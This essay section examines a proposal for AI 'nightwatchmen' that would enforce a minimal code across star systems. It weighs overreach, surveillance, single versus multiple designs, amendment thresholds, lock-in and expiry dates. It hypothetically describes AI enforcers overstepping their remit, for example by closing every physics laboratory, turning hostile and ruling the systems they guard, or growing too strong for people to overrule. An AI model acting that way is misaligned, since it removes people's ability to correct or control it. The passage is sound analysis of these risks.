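A nightwatchman could go wrong without anyone capturing it. The easiest cause to prevent is random damage to its software. Each copy could calculate a 256-bit hash of its own code and compare it with the original's hash. A randomly damaged copy would have about a 1 in 10^77 chance of passing.

The check does not help if the original was wrong, and it is hard to apply to a nightwatchman that changes by learning. A nightwatchman that could not learn would keep its goals, but it might fail to recognise a new way of triggering vacuum decay. Forethought expects scientists to know which galactic catastrophes are possible before the probes leave, so it doubts that nightwatchmen will need updates about new ones. But they could still need updates about whether a strange new kind of mind can suffer, because that cannot be worked out from physics.

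Even a correct goal could lead a nightwatchman to do far more than its designers wanted. If it were ordered to keep the risk from its system below 10^−19 per century, it might close every physics laboratory, because nobody could show that even an ordinary laboratory posed so little risk.

Forethought proposes giving the nightwatchman a narrow remit. It hopes that monitoring large-scale industry would be enough, without watching every individual. That might detect superweapons and unauthorised spacecraft, but probably not attempts to disable the nightwatchman, because people plan revolts by talking to each other. A nightwatchman that listened for plots would hear everything a secret police force hears, even if it ignored whatever was unrelated to them.

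Forethought accepts that such surveillance could make the future worse for people who value privacy, freedom or self-determination. It also thinks nobody should trust any present government with this power, because technology that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. It would therefore probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the machines would enforce only the universal code.

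Nobody can give such guarantees today. To prove that a machine would prevent astronomical suffering and do nothing else, engineers would need an exact definition of suffering, which philosophers do not have. It would be easier to prove the limits of a simpler machine, such as Watts's monitors, which could only raise an alarm. But someone else would have to respond to the alarm, and they would need enough power to defeat the offender.

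### One design or many

If all nightwatchmen are copies of one design, a single flaw could disable or corrupt them all. Forethought considers having several very different designs enforce the same code, but each extra design adds another chance for a flaw.

Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that leaves its star systems unguarded. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every system is unguarded. With fifty independent designs, each guarding 2 per cent of the systems, the chance that at least one is flawed is

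1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

Each flawed design then leaves 2 per cent of systems unguarded. The average share of unguarded systems is 1 per cent in both cases.

If harm stays within one territory, fifty designs are better for anyone who mainly wants to avoid losing everything. The chance of all fifty failing is only 1 in 10^100, so part of the civilisation would almost certainly remain protected. But a catastrophe that spreads would destroy the protected systems too, so one flawed design could be enough to kill everyone.

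How much worse fifty designs are depends on how long the flaws last. Take a galaxy of 100 billion systems, where each unguarded system has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting such a catastrophe and guarded systems never start one. After T centuries, the chance that a catastrophe has occurred is

- one design: 0.01 × (1 − e^(−0.1T))
- fifty designs: 1 − (0.99 + 0.01e^(−0.002T))^50

| Time | One design | Fifty designs |
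|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.095% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 years | 0.6% | 1% |
| 10,000 years | 1% | 9% |
| 1 million years | 1% | 39% |

Using one enforcer design everywhere and using fifty different designs are almost equally safe in the first century, because few unguarded systems would have caused a catastrophe by then. Over a million years, a catastrophe would be almost certain even if only one of the fifty designs failed and left 2 per cent of systems unguarded, so survival depends on every design working. Fifty designs would be nearly as safe as one if people could find and repair flaws within a few centuries, but a repair sent across the galaxy would take far longer to arrive.

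A flaw could also make a nightwatchman turn on the people it guards. If star systems are easy to defend, using many designs is safer than using one. A single design that turned hostile would rule every system, but if fifty designs each guarded an equal share, one hostile design would rule 2 per cent of the systems and the others could keep it out of the rest.

Another arrangement would put the same three designs in every system and let them act only by majority vote. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least two are flawed is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. Both kinds of harm would then be over thirty times less likely than with a single design, provided that no design could defeat the other two.

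Experience with ordinary software suggests that enforcers with different designs might still fail in the same situations. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. They ran each program on a million test cases and found that the programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Using several designs also wouldn't correct a mistake in the code of prohibitions, because every design would enforce the same code.

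### A bad code made permanent

Forethought calls its proposal a lock-in event and says it is good that no past government could make its laws permanent. A code could stop moral and social progress if it forbids too much, and would leave loopholes for rogue actors if it forbids too little.

Even a short code could contain a terrible mistake. Forethought's list includes respect for property rights, and in 1800 the law in much of the Americas treated some people as property. A perfect enforcer of that law would have returned every escaped slave. In March 1861, the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment meant to prevent any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it, but the Civil War began the next month and it never took effect.

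Forethought argues that its short code may involve close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe. Other proposals would fix far more in advance, for example by having a wise AI make every important decision in each system.

Legitimate authorities could still amend the code, but making it harder to amend, to guard against capture, also makes mistakes harder to fix. If people amend the code by voting, the share of votes required determines how large a faction must be to capture the code or block a correction.

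| Share of votes needed to amend | Faction that can rewrite the code alone | Faction that can block every correction |
|---|---|---|
| Just over half | Just over half | Half |
| Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Just over a third |
| 90% | 90% | Just over 10% |
| 99% | 99% | Just over 1% |

In the survey, 11 to 25 per cent of respondents in six countries met all the conditions for supporting eternal punishment. If such people voted together, a 90 per cent threshold would let them block a new ban on torturing criminals. A simple majority rule would allow the ban to pass despite their opposition, but it would also allow a majority to remove all protection from digital minds.

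Capture is also harder to reverse than delay. A faction that rewrote the code could abolish further amendments, whereas a code that was merely hard to amend could still improve later. If factions had a 0.1 per cent chance per century of capturing the code this way, there would be an even chance of permanent capture within about 69,000 years. To prevent this, the code could make some rules unamendable. Germany's 1949 constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish its basic principles of democracy and human dignity. This works only if the drafters choose the right rules to protect, because a mistake in a protected rule would be the hardest to correct.

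Distance makes it unclear who could legitimately amend the code. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, far shorter than the delay to even the nearest star. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages from the centre. Each nightwatchman there would have to keep the last version of the code it received or let it be changed by local people, who might want to remove the ban that protected their victims.

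Participants in the AI Futures Project's discussion of *AI 2040* considered ways to keep plans open to correction. One argued that great uncertainty about the right policies is a reason to prefer plans that people can amend. Others discussed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they had thought about it much longer. In one version, the AI would simulate many ways a person might develop, predict what those future selves would do to help the present one, and act only where they agreed.

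A nightwatchman could amend its own code by adopting changes that simulated people agree to, which would avoid a vote that a faction could win. But the people living under the code would have to accept these changes without being able to check the simulations easily. The simulated people might also be able to suffer, so running the simulations could cause some of the harm that the code was supposed to prevent.

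### Expiry dates

An expiry date would end a bad arrangement unless people chose to renew it, so nobody would need to win a vote to abolish it. In Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill proposes making major new institutions for governing superintelligence explicitly temporary, with founding documents that require reauthorisation after a fixed period.

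MacAskill's precedent is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim agreements, and MacAskill says that making the terms temporary helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations for definitive agreements started in 1969, and these came into force in 1973. Under the definitive agreements, the United States gave up its original voting majority.

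Intelsat is encouraging evidence that a leading power can accept temporary terms and later give up some control. But the United States needed the other members' cooperation because an international call requires a ground station at each end, while a nightwatchman would not need anyone's cooperation to stay in power.

Governments often renew surveillance powers that were meant to expire. In the Patriot Act of 2001, the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 provisions. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020. That is a poor record for a democracy with a free press and regular elections, although the two lapses show that expiry dates sometimes work.

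It is also unclear what should happen when a nightwatchman's authority expires. If the nightwatchman switches off, anyone who wants to do something forbidden only has to wait until then. If it keeps enforcing the old code until people agree on a new one, those who like the old code can preserve it by refusing to agree. A renewal vote across the Milky Way could take 150,000 years. Each star system could vote separately, but the cruellest rulers would have the strongest reason not to renew. If one system in a million declined, a galaxy of 100 billion systems would have 100,000 without a nightwatchman.

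MacAskill's proposal therefore looks more useful before interstellar settlement begins. Within the solar system, people could try out an enforcer for a few decades, replace its code, and renegotiate with communication delays of hours. They could also refuse to send it to the stars if it performed badly, provided they had kept it too weak to overrule them.

In Forethought's proposal, the nightwatchmen would switch off only after cosmic expansion had separated the galaxies. The share of lives under surveillance would be even smaller if civilisation first lay dormant for billions of years. But Forethought concedes that switching off so late would not prevent s-risks. The smallest stars can burn for about ten trillion years, so if the nightwatchmen switched off after 100 billion years, controllers would be free to torment digital minds for the remaining 99 per cent of that time. The nightwatchmen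 could keep enforcing only the ban on astronomical suffering, but then people would have to live for trillions of years under machines they could not remove.
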